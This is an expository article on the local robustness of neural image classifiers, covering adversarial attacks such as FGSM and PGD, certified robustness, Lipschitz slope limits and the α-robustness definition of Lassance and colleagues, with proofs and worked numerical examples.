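# Local robustness of a classifier as a slope limit within a radius of the data, and the training methods it describes

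## Classifier scores, perturbations and slopes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary inputs, but a change too small for a person to notice can alter the class they assign. A robust classifier assigns the same class after small changes, and a locally robust one does so near particular inputs, usually the examples used to train or test it. One way to make this precise is to limit the network's slope, the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019), Lassance, Gripon and colleagues called a network robust if this slope is at most α within a distance r of each data point, and they used the definition to compare several training methods.

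### From input to prediction

Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per class. The score function F maps the input x to these scores, and the network predicts the class with the largest score.

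Many networks then apply softmax, which turns scores z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Softmax turns scores of (2, 1, 0) into about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The extreme case is a one-hot output, which has 1 for one class and 0 for all the others, as training labels do. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class. Minimizing it pushes the output towards the one-hot vector of that class, which softmax can approach but never reach.

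Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change any prediction, but it raises the softmax probability of the first class from about 0.67 for (2, 1, 0) to 0.99995 for (20, 10, 0). Apparent confidence therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and a network can become more confident without becoming any harder to fool.

### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the input, one for each entry. Two measures of its size are common:

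- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of entries.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

For δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L∞ norm is 0.04. The two are close because δ has only three entries. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 (about 0.031) to every colour value has an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74, which is √3072 times as large. A radius or a slope therefore means little without the norm. RobustBench, a public catalogue of robust models, tests CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in L∞ and at 0.5 in L2. An L2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about 2.3/255.

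### Searching for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies, although it classifies x correctly and δ is no larger than a stated limit ε. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the phenomenon to the way small changes to many inputs add up. A linear score w·x is the sum of the input entries times their weights, so a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no entry may change by more than ε, the score changes most when every entry moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 0.96, though no colour value moves by more than about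 3% of its range. Random signs would typically move the score by about 0.02, because most of the contributions cancel. This is why a network can tolerate random noise well and still fail against a perturbation of the same size chosen to change its score.

A network is not linear, but over short distances its loss often nearly is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues relies on that. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each input value raises the loss, and makes one full step:

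x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where y is the correct class. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single long step can miss an adversarial example if the loss curves along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. PGD starts from a random point within ε of x and moves each value a little in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the new point lies outside the permitted region, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside. For the L∞ norm, this only means clipping each value to within ε of its original. PGD then computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

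Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on such examples, and it classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, because the extra steps found more perturbations that caused errors.

### Robust accuracy, attacks and certificates

Let f(x) denote the class that the classifier predicts for input x. The classifier is robust at x for size ε if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A robust prediction can still be wrong, since this condition only requires the prediction to stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to size ε. At ε = 0, it equals ordinary accuracy.

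Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every perturbation within the radius. A successful attack shows that the classifier isn't robust at that example, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but can't underestimate it. The error can be large. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a fixed procedure, AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

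Some of the failures came from the scale of the scores. When the softmax value of the correct class is nearly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly 0, and limited-precision arithmetic rounds it to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this by dividing one CIFAR-10 model's scores by a constant. The predictions stayed the same, but PGD found adversarial examples it had missed before.

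Better attacks have reduced the error but not eliminated it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. At 4/255 in L∞, the best has an accuracy of 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, while the weakest has 46.5% and 42.2%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on such images.

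A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof, computed for one input, that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction, and that size is the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define certified robust accuracy as the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof covers ε. Because a proof may fail to cover an example that is in fact robust, this share can only underestimate:

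certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack causes it to misclassify 300 of those, and certificates prove that 350 are robust. Its robust accuracy on this set is between 35% and 50%. Computing the exact value is infeasible for large networks because deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a point is NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Certificates also tend to be for smaller perturbations than attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), by Prach and Lampert, uses the standard L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for its attacks.

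### The Lipschitz condition

The cheapest certificates rest on a limit on slope. A function F satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The smallest L that works is the global Lipschitz constant. If the condition only has to hold for pairs of inputs inside one ball (all points within some distance of a centre), the smallest L is the local Lipschitz constant on that ball. The condition applies to the scores rather than the predicted class, which jumps from one value to another at a boundary and so has no limit on its slope there.

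The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, shows the difference between global and local constants. Its slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is largest at x = 0, so its global constant is the slope there, 1/4. Between x = 4 and x = 6 the curve is almost flat, and the local constant is about 0.018, roughly a fourteenth of the global one. Widening the interval around 5 until it includes 0 raises the local constant to 1/4.

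For a differentiable function with many inputs and one output, the L2 constant is the largest length of the gradient in the region. The constant depends on the norm used to measure the input. The linear score with 3,072 weights of 0.01 has an L2 constant of 0.55 but an L∞ constant of 30.7. Multiplying 30.7 by 8/255 gives the shift of 0.96 that the worst perturbation produced.

The slope limit also depends on whether the output is measured before or after softmax. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in L2, correcting earlier papers that gave it as 1. Applying softmax to the scores therefore at least halves any L2 limit on the slope.

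Computing the exact global Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard. An upper bound is easy to compute, because the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, and the L2 constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This bound is often far above the true constant. Twenty layers with constant 2 give a bound of about a million, which the network would reach only if each layer's most stretched output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Standard self-attention, the layer type at the core of language models, has no finite global constant, although it has a finite local constant on every ball.

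In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of this kind layer by layer for an ImageNet network. They pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not imply that such examples exist. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a guarantee that depends only on the local constant in a ball around the input, which may be much smaller than the global bound.

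### Score gap and boundary distance

Papers on robustness use the word "margin" for two different quantities. The score gap, or logit margin, is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. Its unit is that of the output. The boundary distance, or input margin, is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, in the unit of the input. In symbols, with y now the predicted class:

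score gap = F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x)

boundary distance = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

One forward pass through the network gives the score gap, but robustness at a point depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which is intractable to compute exactly for deep networks. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies the gap by ten but leaves the distance unchanged, so a large gap by itself is no evidence of robustness. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a score gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, yet the gap shrinks to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A known limit on the slope converts a gap into a safe distance, so for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, they could certify a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

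A slope limit prevents the gap from being large close to the boundary, but it allows a small gap far from it. Suppose the gap can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance. One input may have a gap of 0.9 at distance 1 and another a gap of 0.5 at distance 2, so the input with the smaller gap is safer. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) make this argument in general form in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They also measured how well the gap and the boundary distance agree in practice, using an attack to estimate the distance. In most of the robustly trained CIFAR models they examined, the two measures ranked images similarly, with correlations of up to 0.86, but two models were clear exceptions. Robust training thus commonly produces this agreement, but a slope limit does not guarantee it.

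### Penalties and built-in constraints

There are two broad ways to give a network a smaller slope. A regulariser is a term added to the training loss that penalises an unwanted property, so that training minimises

ordinary loss + λ · penalty

with a number λ that sets the weight of the penalty. A constraint built into the network restricts the functions that the network can represent at all.

The function w·x, with a single weight w, shows the difference between penalising a slope and constraining it. Let the ordinary loss be (w − 3)², which is lowest at a slope of 3, and suppose we want a slope of at most 1. With an added penalty λw², training settles at w = 3/(1 + λ). The slope is still 2.7 at λ = 0.1, and it meets the target only when λ is at least 2. A deep network has no such formula, so one has to choose λ by trial and measure the slope afterwards. One can instead build in the constraint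 by training an unrestricted number θ and using w = θ / max(1, |θ|) as the weight. Then w lies between −1 and 1 for any θ, and training ends at w = 1.

In a full network, the analogous construction divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which limits the layer's L2 slope to 1. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way of estimating a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes the divisor too small, which leaves the real slope slightly above 1. A certificate that assumes a slope of 1 then gives a larger radius than has been proved.

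## The definition: a slope limit within a radius of each data point

A limit on the global Lipschitz constant restricts a network's slope everywhere, even far from any data. Lassance and colleagues restrict it only near chosen points. Their Definition 1 calls a score function F α-robust over a domain R, for a radius r > 0, if

‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖ ≤ α‖ε‖ for every x in R and every ε with ‖ε‖ < r.

In this formula, ε is the perturbation itself, not a limit on its size. The domain R is the set of points to which perturbations are added. It could contain every possible input, but Lassance and colleagues mostly take it to be the training examples. The condition applies within radius r of each point in R, and the slope α is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the condition allows. Lassance and colleagues use one norm throughout, usually L2 or L∞, and take F to be the network's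 output after softmax, so every entry lies between 0 and 1.

If a network is 2-robust at radius 0.1 in the L∞ norm, changing each colour value of a training image by at most 0.03 changes each class's output by at most 0.06. The condition does not limit the change in output if any colour value changes by more than 0.1.

The definition doesn't mention the correct class. A constant function is 0-robust at every radius, so a small α is useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

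### The smallest slope at each radius

Any function that is α-robust is also robust for every larger α, so the informative number is the smallest one that works. Lassance and colleagues write it as

α_lim(F, r) = inf { α : F is α-robust over R at radius r }.

α_lim equals the largest value of ‖F(x + ε) − F(x)‖ / ‖ε‖ over all x in R and all nonzero ε shorter than r (strictly, the supremum, since no perturbation need reach it). A larger radius admits more perturbations, so α_lim never falls as r grows. The slope limit of a single function therefore depends on the radius, and Lassance and colleagues describe robustness as a trade-off between the two.

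For a differentiable function with one input and one output, and finitely many points in R, α_lim approaches the steepest gradient at those points as r shrinks to zero. At large radii, α_lim levels off if the output is bounded. For example, an output between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so the ratio at distance t is at most 1/t, and distant points stop affecting α_lim.

Computing the curve for a real network is hard. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies the same condition at a single point is co-NP-complete in the L∞ norm. No known method can decide this efficiently for every network. Trying perturbations is easy but can miss the worst one, as attacks can, so it gives only a lower bound on α_lim.

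### The sigmoid with two data points

Lassance and colleagues illustrate the curve with the sigmoid function and R = {−10, 10}. One can think of −10 and 10 as training examples of different classes, with the class boundary at 0, where the output is 1/2. Because the sigmoid is symmetric, both points give the same slopes, so it is enough to start from −10.

At −10 the output is about 0.000045. One unit to the right it is about 0.000123, so the slope between the two points is about 0.00008. Ten units to the right the output is 0.5, and the slope from −10 is 0.5/10 = 0.05. This slope peaks at 0.074 at a distance of about 12.4, where the output is 0.917. Further out the output hardly rises as the distance grows, so the slope falls, and α_lim stays at 0.074 for every larger radius.

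The table compares these values with the local Lipschitz constant on the same interval.

| Radius r | α_lim(r) | Local Lipschitz constant within r of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.00012 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 12.4 | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.25 |

Lassance and colleagues interpret the near-zero values at small radii as robustness around the two points, and the rise near r = 10 as the boundary between the classes. The values in the α_lim column never reach the sigmoid's steepest slope, 0.25, even at radii that include the boundary. The slope from −10 to 0 is the curve's average slope over that interval, which is low because the curve is almost flat for most of it.

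### Slopes from a point and slopes within a ball

Lassance and colleagues describe an α-robust function as "locally α-Lipschitz" around each point of R. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a local Lipschitz constant limits the slope between every pair of points in the ball, whereas Definition 1 limits only the slope between the centre and each other point. A function with local constant L on each ball is L-robust, but an α-robust function may have a local constant much larger than α. For example, at r = 10 the sigmoid is 0.05-robust but has a local constant of 0.25.

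The definition does imply something about other pairs. If u and v both lie within r of a data point x, the change from u to v is at most the change from u to x plus the change from x to v:

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ α‖u − x‖ + α‖v − x‖ < 2αr.

This limits how much the outputs at u and v can differ but not the slope between them, because the bound doesn't shrink as u and v approach each other. F can even jump if the jump is small enough relative to its distance from x.

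The gap matters for images outside R. Let z be a new image at distance s from a training example x, and let η be a perturbation that keeps it within r of x. The same argument bounds the change in output by α(2s + ‖η‖). With α = 1, s = 0.05 and ‖η‖ = 0.01, the bound is 0.11, whereas a local Lipschitz constant of 1 would give 0.01. If z lies outside every ball, Definition 1 gives no bound. A small α_lim over the training set is therefore weak evidence about test images, and assessing those requires including them in R.

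Lewis and Pang (2008), in *Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization*, call the limiting slope from a point the calmness modulus and the limiting slope over nearby pairs the Lipschitz modulus. Their example of how far the two can differ is F(x) = x² sin(1/x²), with F(0) = 0. The sine lies between −1 and 1, so |F(x)| is at most x², and the slope from 0 to x is at most |x|. With R = {0}, α_lim(0.1) is therefore at most 0.1, and α_lim shrinks to zero with the radius. But the function oscillates faster and faster near 0. Around x = 0.01 the slope between nearby points reaches about 200, and F has no finite Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0. Wurm gives a cruder example, a function equal to x at rational numbers and to 0 at irrational ones. Its slope from 0 is at most 1, although it is discontinuous everywhere except at 0.

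A ReLU network can't behave like this, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and so has a finite Lipschitz constant. The ratio between its two slopes can still be arbitrarily large, because the network can contain a short, arbitrarily steep transition away from the data.

*On local Lipschitz one sets* (2026) calls a function "pointwise Lipschitz" where the slope from the point is finite and "locally Lipschitz" where the slope over nearby pairs of points is finite. Karn and Mandal (2024), in *A generalization of Lipschitz mappings*, also distinguish a function that is Lipschitz at a point from one that is locally Lipschitz there. Their condition for being Lipschitz at a point x₀ compares x₀ with every other point, which corresponds to Definition 1 with R = {x₀} and r = ∞.

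Machine learning papers use the term "local Lipschitz constant" more loosely. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) defines it over an open set, as mathematicians do. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses it for the largest slope from one nominal input. *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) likewise calls a network "locally Lipschitz" on an input when its slope from that input has an upper limit. Two papers can therefore correctly report different constants for the same network and ball.

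### A slope limit and a fixed cap on the change

A weaker condition than Definition 1 caps the change in output at some number δ throughout the ball. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this cap standard robustness and the slope condition Lipschitz robustness. A slope limit α within radius r implies a cap of αr. The converse fails because under a cap the whole change can happen arbitrarily close to the data point, while the slope condition requires the change to shrink in proportion to the perturbation. For example, the function √|x| changes by at most 0.1 within 0.01 of zero, but its slope from 0 to x is 1/√|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

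Casadio and colleagues tested both conditions on small two-layer networks, trained on images of either clothing or traffic signs. They used Marabou, a program that tries to prove such properties. The networks trained to limit the slope satisfied the cap at 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, while those trained for the cap itself satisfied it at only 65.8% and 24.0%. In these tests, training for the stricter condition was the better way to obtain the weaker one. No network satisfied the slope limit at any image. This result depends on the limit they chose, because every ReLU network satisfies the condition for a large enough α, but it shows that training for a slope limit can fall far short of guaranteeing it.

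Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, applied the condition to networks that steer small simulated gliders. These networks output a control setting instead of a class, but the formula is the same. They penalised the slope around each training point, but couldn't include the distance between inputs in the property they gave to the verifier Marabou. Instead, they checked a fixed cap on the change in output, set at L/ε, where L is the slope limit and ε the radius. A slope limit of L would allow a change of at most L·ε, which is smaller when the radius is below 1. For L = 0.00001 and ε = 0.001, their cap is 0.01, a million times the 0.00000001 that the slope limit allows. Even with this looser cap, the ordinary network met it around only 17.0% of the training points and the penalised one around 23.9%.

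### From local slopes to a global constant

If F is α-Lipschitz everywhere, it is α-robust for every R and r. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020), the doctoral thesis of the 2019 paper's first author, states that a function is α-Lipschitz exactly when it is α-robust with R equal to the whole input space and r = ∞.

Wurm points out that if the condition holds at every input, it is equivalent to the ordinary Lipschitz condition for any radius r, not only an infinite one. The straight line between any two inputs x and x′ can be divided into n equal steps, each shorter than r. Every step starts at a point of R, so it changes the output by at most α‖x − x′‖/n. The n steps together change it by at most α‖x − x′‖, which is the Lipschitz condition. Lewis and Pang use the same chain of short steps to show that slopes from all the points near x determine the Lipschitz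 modulus at x, provided that the line between any two of those points stays inside the function's domain.

So Definition 1 is weaker than a global limit because R leaves gaps; a small radius alone wouldn't make it weaker. If R contains only the training examples, a chain of short steps from one class to another soon reaches a point where the definition imposes no condition.

Lassance and colleagues use two training examples, x and x′, of different classes to show how sharply a classifier's output can change in those gaps. The classifier divides the space with the hyperplane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them, and outputs 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Its output jumps at the hyperplane, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. But any perturbation of x or x′ shorter than half the distance between them stays on the same side and leaves the output unchanged, so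 α_lim = 0 at r = ‖x − x′‖/2. The definition excludes the hyperplane even at this radius because it requires ‖ε‖ < r.

The same reasoning works for any finite training set in which no two examples of different classes have the same input. A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs the class of the closest training example, here as a one-hot vector. Lassance and colleagues state that this classifier is 0-robust at radius D/2, where D is the smallest distance between two training examples of different classes.

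The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perturbation ε shorter than D/2 moves a training example x to a point whose nearest training example x′ has a different class from x. Then x′ is at least as close to x + ε as x is, so the distance from x + ε to x′ is at most ‖ε‖. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2‖ε‖ < D, which contradicts the choice of D.

A classifier can therefore always reach perfect accuracy on the training set with a slope of zero within a small enough radius of each data point, whereas a global slope limit may rule out perfect accuracy. How small the radius must be depends on the distances between classes, which Lassance and colleagues also examined in real image collections. The nearest-neighbour argument can't be used to predict accuracy on new images.

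### Composing the layers

Most training methods act on a network's layers one at a time. Lassance and colleagues prove that slope limits on the layers combine into a slope limit for the whole network. The full proof is in the thesis.

Let the network F apply layers f₁, …, f_m in order. Let αₖ be the slope limit of layer k, and let Pₖ = α₁ · … · αₖ, with P₀ = 1. By the proposition, F is P_m-robust over R at radius r if every layer k is αₖ-robust at radius r · Pₖ₋₁ around the points to which the previous layers send the data. Each layer has to satisfy its limit only around those points.

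The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Fix a data point x and a perturbation ε shorter than r. The claim is that after k layers the output has changed by at most Pₖ‖ε‖. For k = 1 this is the assumption about the first layer. Suppose it holds after k layers, and write the change so far as

ε′ = Gₖ(x + ε) − Gₖ(x), so that ‖ε′‖ ≤ Pₖ‖ε‖.

If Pₖ is positive, ε′ is shorter than r · Pₖ, which is the radius within which layer k + 1 satisfies its own limit. That layer therefore gives

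‖fₖ₊₁(Gₖ(x) + ε′) − fₖ₊₁(Gₖ(x))‖ ≤ αₖ₊₁‖ε′‖ ≤ Pₖ₊₁‖ε‖,

which is the claim for k + 1 layers. If Pₖ is zero, the perturbation has already vanished, and the remaining layers receive the same input with or without it.

The 2019 paper states the proposition only for layers with αₖ ≤ 1. The thesis omits this condition because no step of the proof uses it. The radius at which each successive layer has to satisfy its limit stays the same or shrinks when slopes are at most 1 and can grow when they are larger, but the proof holds in both cases. The more general version is useful in practice because ordinary training doesn't keep the slope of every layer below 1.

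A three-layer network with one number as input shows how the radii work. Suppose the data point is x = 1 and the radius is r = 0.5.

| Layer | Data point on entry | Radius needed | Slope from that point | Global constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) = 2x | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| f₂(y) = ReLU(y − 2.5) | 2 | 0.5 · 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₃(z) = 3z | 0 | 0.5 · 2 · 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

The middle layer outputs 0 at y = 2 and stays at 0 until y reaches 2.5. At the edge of the ball, y = 3, it outputs 0.5, so its slope from the data point is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The product of the three slopes is 2 · 0.5 · 3 = 3, half the product of the global constants. The bound is exact in this case because the network outputs 0 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = 1.5, a slope of 3. If r is 0.25 instead, the middle layer outputs 0 throughout the ball, so its slope and the whole network's slope are both 0.

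As with global constants, the product is usually too high. For example, if we replace the last layer with f₃(z) = 3 · min(z, 0.2), which stops rising at z = 0.2, its slope from 0 is still 3, so the product doesn't change. But the network's true α_lim at radius 0.5 drops to about 1.71. The middle layer is steepest at the far edge of the ball, where the last layer has already stopped rising, so no single perturbation reaches the maximum slope of both layers.

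Avant and Morgansen prove a similar product rule for slopes from a nominal input. They also give a formula for the slope of one ReLU from its nominal input y₀, which is (ReLU(ȳ) − ReLU(y₀)) / (ȳ − y₀), where ȳ is the largest input it can receive. In the middle layer above, the ReLU receives −0.5 at the data point and at most 0.5 within the ball, so the formula again gives 0.5. Avant and Morgansen bound the slopes of AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, layer by layer in this way. The resulting guarantees against adversarial examples were orders of magnitude better than those from the global constant.

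The proposition doesn't specify how to divide a target slope among the layers. For an overall slope of 0.1 in ten layers, each layer could have a slope of about 0.79, or one layer could have 0.1 and the rest 1. Lassance and colleagues note that most methods treat all layers alike, and suspect that concentrating the restriction on a few would keep training from converging. The thesis adds an objection specific to residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input. Setting that result to zero effectively removes the block and leaves a slope of exactly 1, but this isn't possible for a block that must have a slope of 0.1.

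### Sharp transitions at class boundaries

The 2019 paper and the thesis disagree about what a robust function should look like between the classes. The paper's introduction says that sharp transitions can be expected near class boundaries, but a few sentences later it says that robust functions "should not have sharp transitions in boundary regions". The thesis repeats most of this passage but says that they "should be able to yield sharp transitions" there. In the discussion of the experiments, the paper associates better robustness with functions that are smooth near the class boundaries, but the thesis changes this to functions that are smooth near the examples.

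The radius determines which wording fits Definition 1. In a simple example, one training point is at 0 with label 0 and another is at 1 with label 1. Each function we compare stays at 0, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The rise is always centered at 0.5, so the functions differ only in its width.

| Width of the rise | Global constant | α_lim is 0 up to | α_lim levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
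| 0 (a jump) | none | r = 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | r = 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | never 0 | 1 |

At radii up to 0.5, half the distance between the examples, the jump has the smallest possible slope, which agrees with the thesis. It stays flat around each example and changes abruptly in the middle, where the definition sets no limit. Beyond 0.5, the ball around each example reaches past the boundary, so the jump has the largest slope of the three and the most gradual rise has the smallest, as the 2019 wording suggests. Lassance and colleagues say they want robustness at a small radius around the training examples, so the thesis's wording matches their stated aim better.

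The choice also affects how one reads a measured curve. If sharp transitions are bad, the level at which α_lim settles matters most, and the function with the widest rise does best. If they are harmless, the radius at which α_lim starts to grow matters most, and the function with the jump does best. The two readings rank the three functions in opposite orders, even though all three have the same boundary distance. With the threshold at 0.5, they assign the same class to every input except possibly the boundary point itself, and an attacker has to move either example by 0.5 to change its class.

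The disagreement affects how useful a global slope limit is in training. Under the 2019 wording, such a limit suppresses something harmful, and its only fault is that it may be too strict for the data. Under the thesis's wording, part of the restriction is unnecessary, because it flattens the function between the classes, where a steep slope need not bring the boundary closer to the examples.

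## From slope and score gap to a safe radius

Definition 1 limits how far a network's output can move, but an attacker succeeds only by changing the predicted class. The prediction stays the same if a perturbation can't move the scores far enough to close the score gap between the winning class and the runner-up.

### Deriving the safe radius

Suppose F is α-robust at radius r around a data point x, with the L2 norm for changes in output. Let y be the predicted class, m the score gap at x, and ε a perturbation shorter than r. Write Δ = F(x + ε) − F(x) for the change in the scores. For any other class j, the lead of y over j after the perturbation is

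F_y(x + ε) − F_j(x + ε) = F_y(x) − F_j(x) + Δ_y − Δ_j ≥ m − |Δ_y − Δ_j|.

For a given length of Δ, the lead shrinks most if the score of y falls, the score of j rises by the same amount and no other score changes. Each of the two scores then changes by ‖Δ‖₂/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2·‖Δ‖₂. Definition 1 gives ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ α‖ε‖, which leaves a lead of at least m − √2·α‖ε‖. This is positive as long as ‖ε‖ is below m/(√2·α). Because the slope limit applies only within r, the prediction can't change for

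‖ε‖ < min(r, m/(√2·α)).

The right-hand side is a safe radius, a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary. It is a certified radius only if α is a proven limit on the slope. An α estimated by trying perturbations may be too low, which would make the radius too large.

If the output is measured in the L∞ norm, the factor √2 becomes 2, because both scores can then change by the full amount. The argument uses only the slopes between x and perturbed inputs, not those between pairs of perturbed inputs, so it doesn't require the stronger condition of a local Lipschitz constant.

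With a score gap of m = 0.8 and a slope limit of α = 2 that holds within a radius of r = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.8/(1.414 · 2) = 0.283. With α = 1, the formula gives 0.566, but the slope limit only holds up to r, so the safe radius is 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 at α = 1.13, so reducing the slope below that value doesn't increase the safe radius unless r grows too. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme case, with a slope of 0 within a radius of D/2, where D is the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. Its safe radius is therefore D/2 whatever its score gap.

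### Choosing the radius

A single function satisfies Definition 1 at many radii, with a different smallest slope α_lim(r) at each. Each pair of radius and slope gives a valid safe radius, so one can compute them all and keep the largest. A larger r raises the cap on the safe radius, but it also admits more perturbations and so can raise the slope, which lowers the other term. The trade-off that Lassance and colleagues describe between slope and radius affects predictions in this way.

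The sigmoid with a data point at −10 shows both effects. The class boundary is at 0, so the point's true distance from it is 10. The sigmoid has a single output, which must rise by almost exactly 0.5 to change the class, so the second term is 0.5 divided by the slope, without the factor √2.

| Radius r | Safe radius from α_lim(r) | Safe radius from the local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
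| 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 12.4 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

At small radii the slope is so low that only r limits the safe radius. With α_lim, the best choice, r = 10, gives the exact distance to the boundary because the slope measured from −10 is still rising when the curve reaches the boundary. A function that rose early and then levelled off before the boundary would have a higher α_lim and a safe radius that was too small. With the local Lipschitz constant, the best r and the resulting safe radius are both about 7.4. The global constant of 0.25 gives a safe radius of only 2.0.

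### The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, built the choice of radius into their guarantee. Their theorem covers any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable. For a ball of radius ρ around x, let G_j(ρ) be the largest length of the gradient of F_y − F_j anywhere in the ball. The predicted class y does not change for any perturbation with

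‖ε‖ ≤ max over ρ > 0 of min( ρ, min over j ≠ y of [F_y(x) − F_j(x)] / G_j(ρ) ).

The gradient's length is its L2 norm when perturbations are measured in the L2 norm. For L∞ perturbations, the gradient's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, as for the linear score with 3,072 weights.

The theorem holds because the lead of y over j changes by at most G_j(ρ) per unit of distance within the ball. If ε is no longer than ρ, the straight line from x to x + ε stays in the ball, so the lead can't reach zero before the distance equals the lead at x divided by G_j(ρ). The safe radius is the smaller of this quotient and ρ. As ρ grows, the quotient falls or stays the same, so the safe radius is largest where the two are equal. Hein and Andriushchenko find this ρ by binary search.

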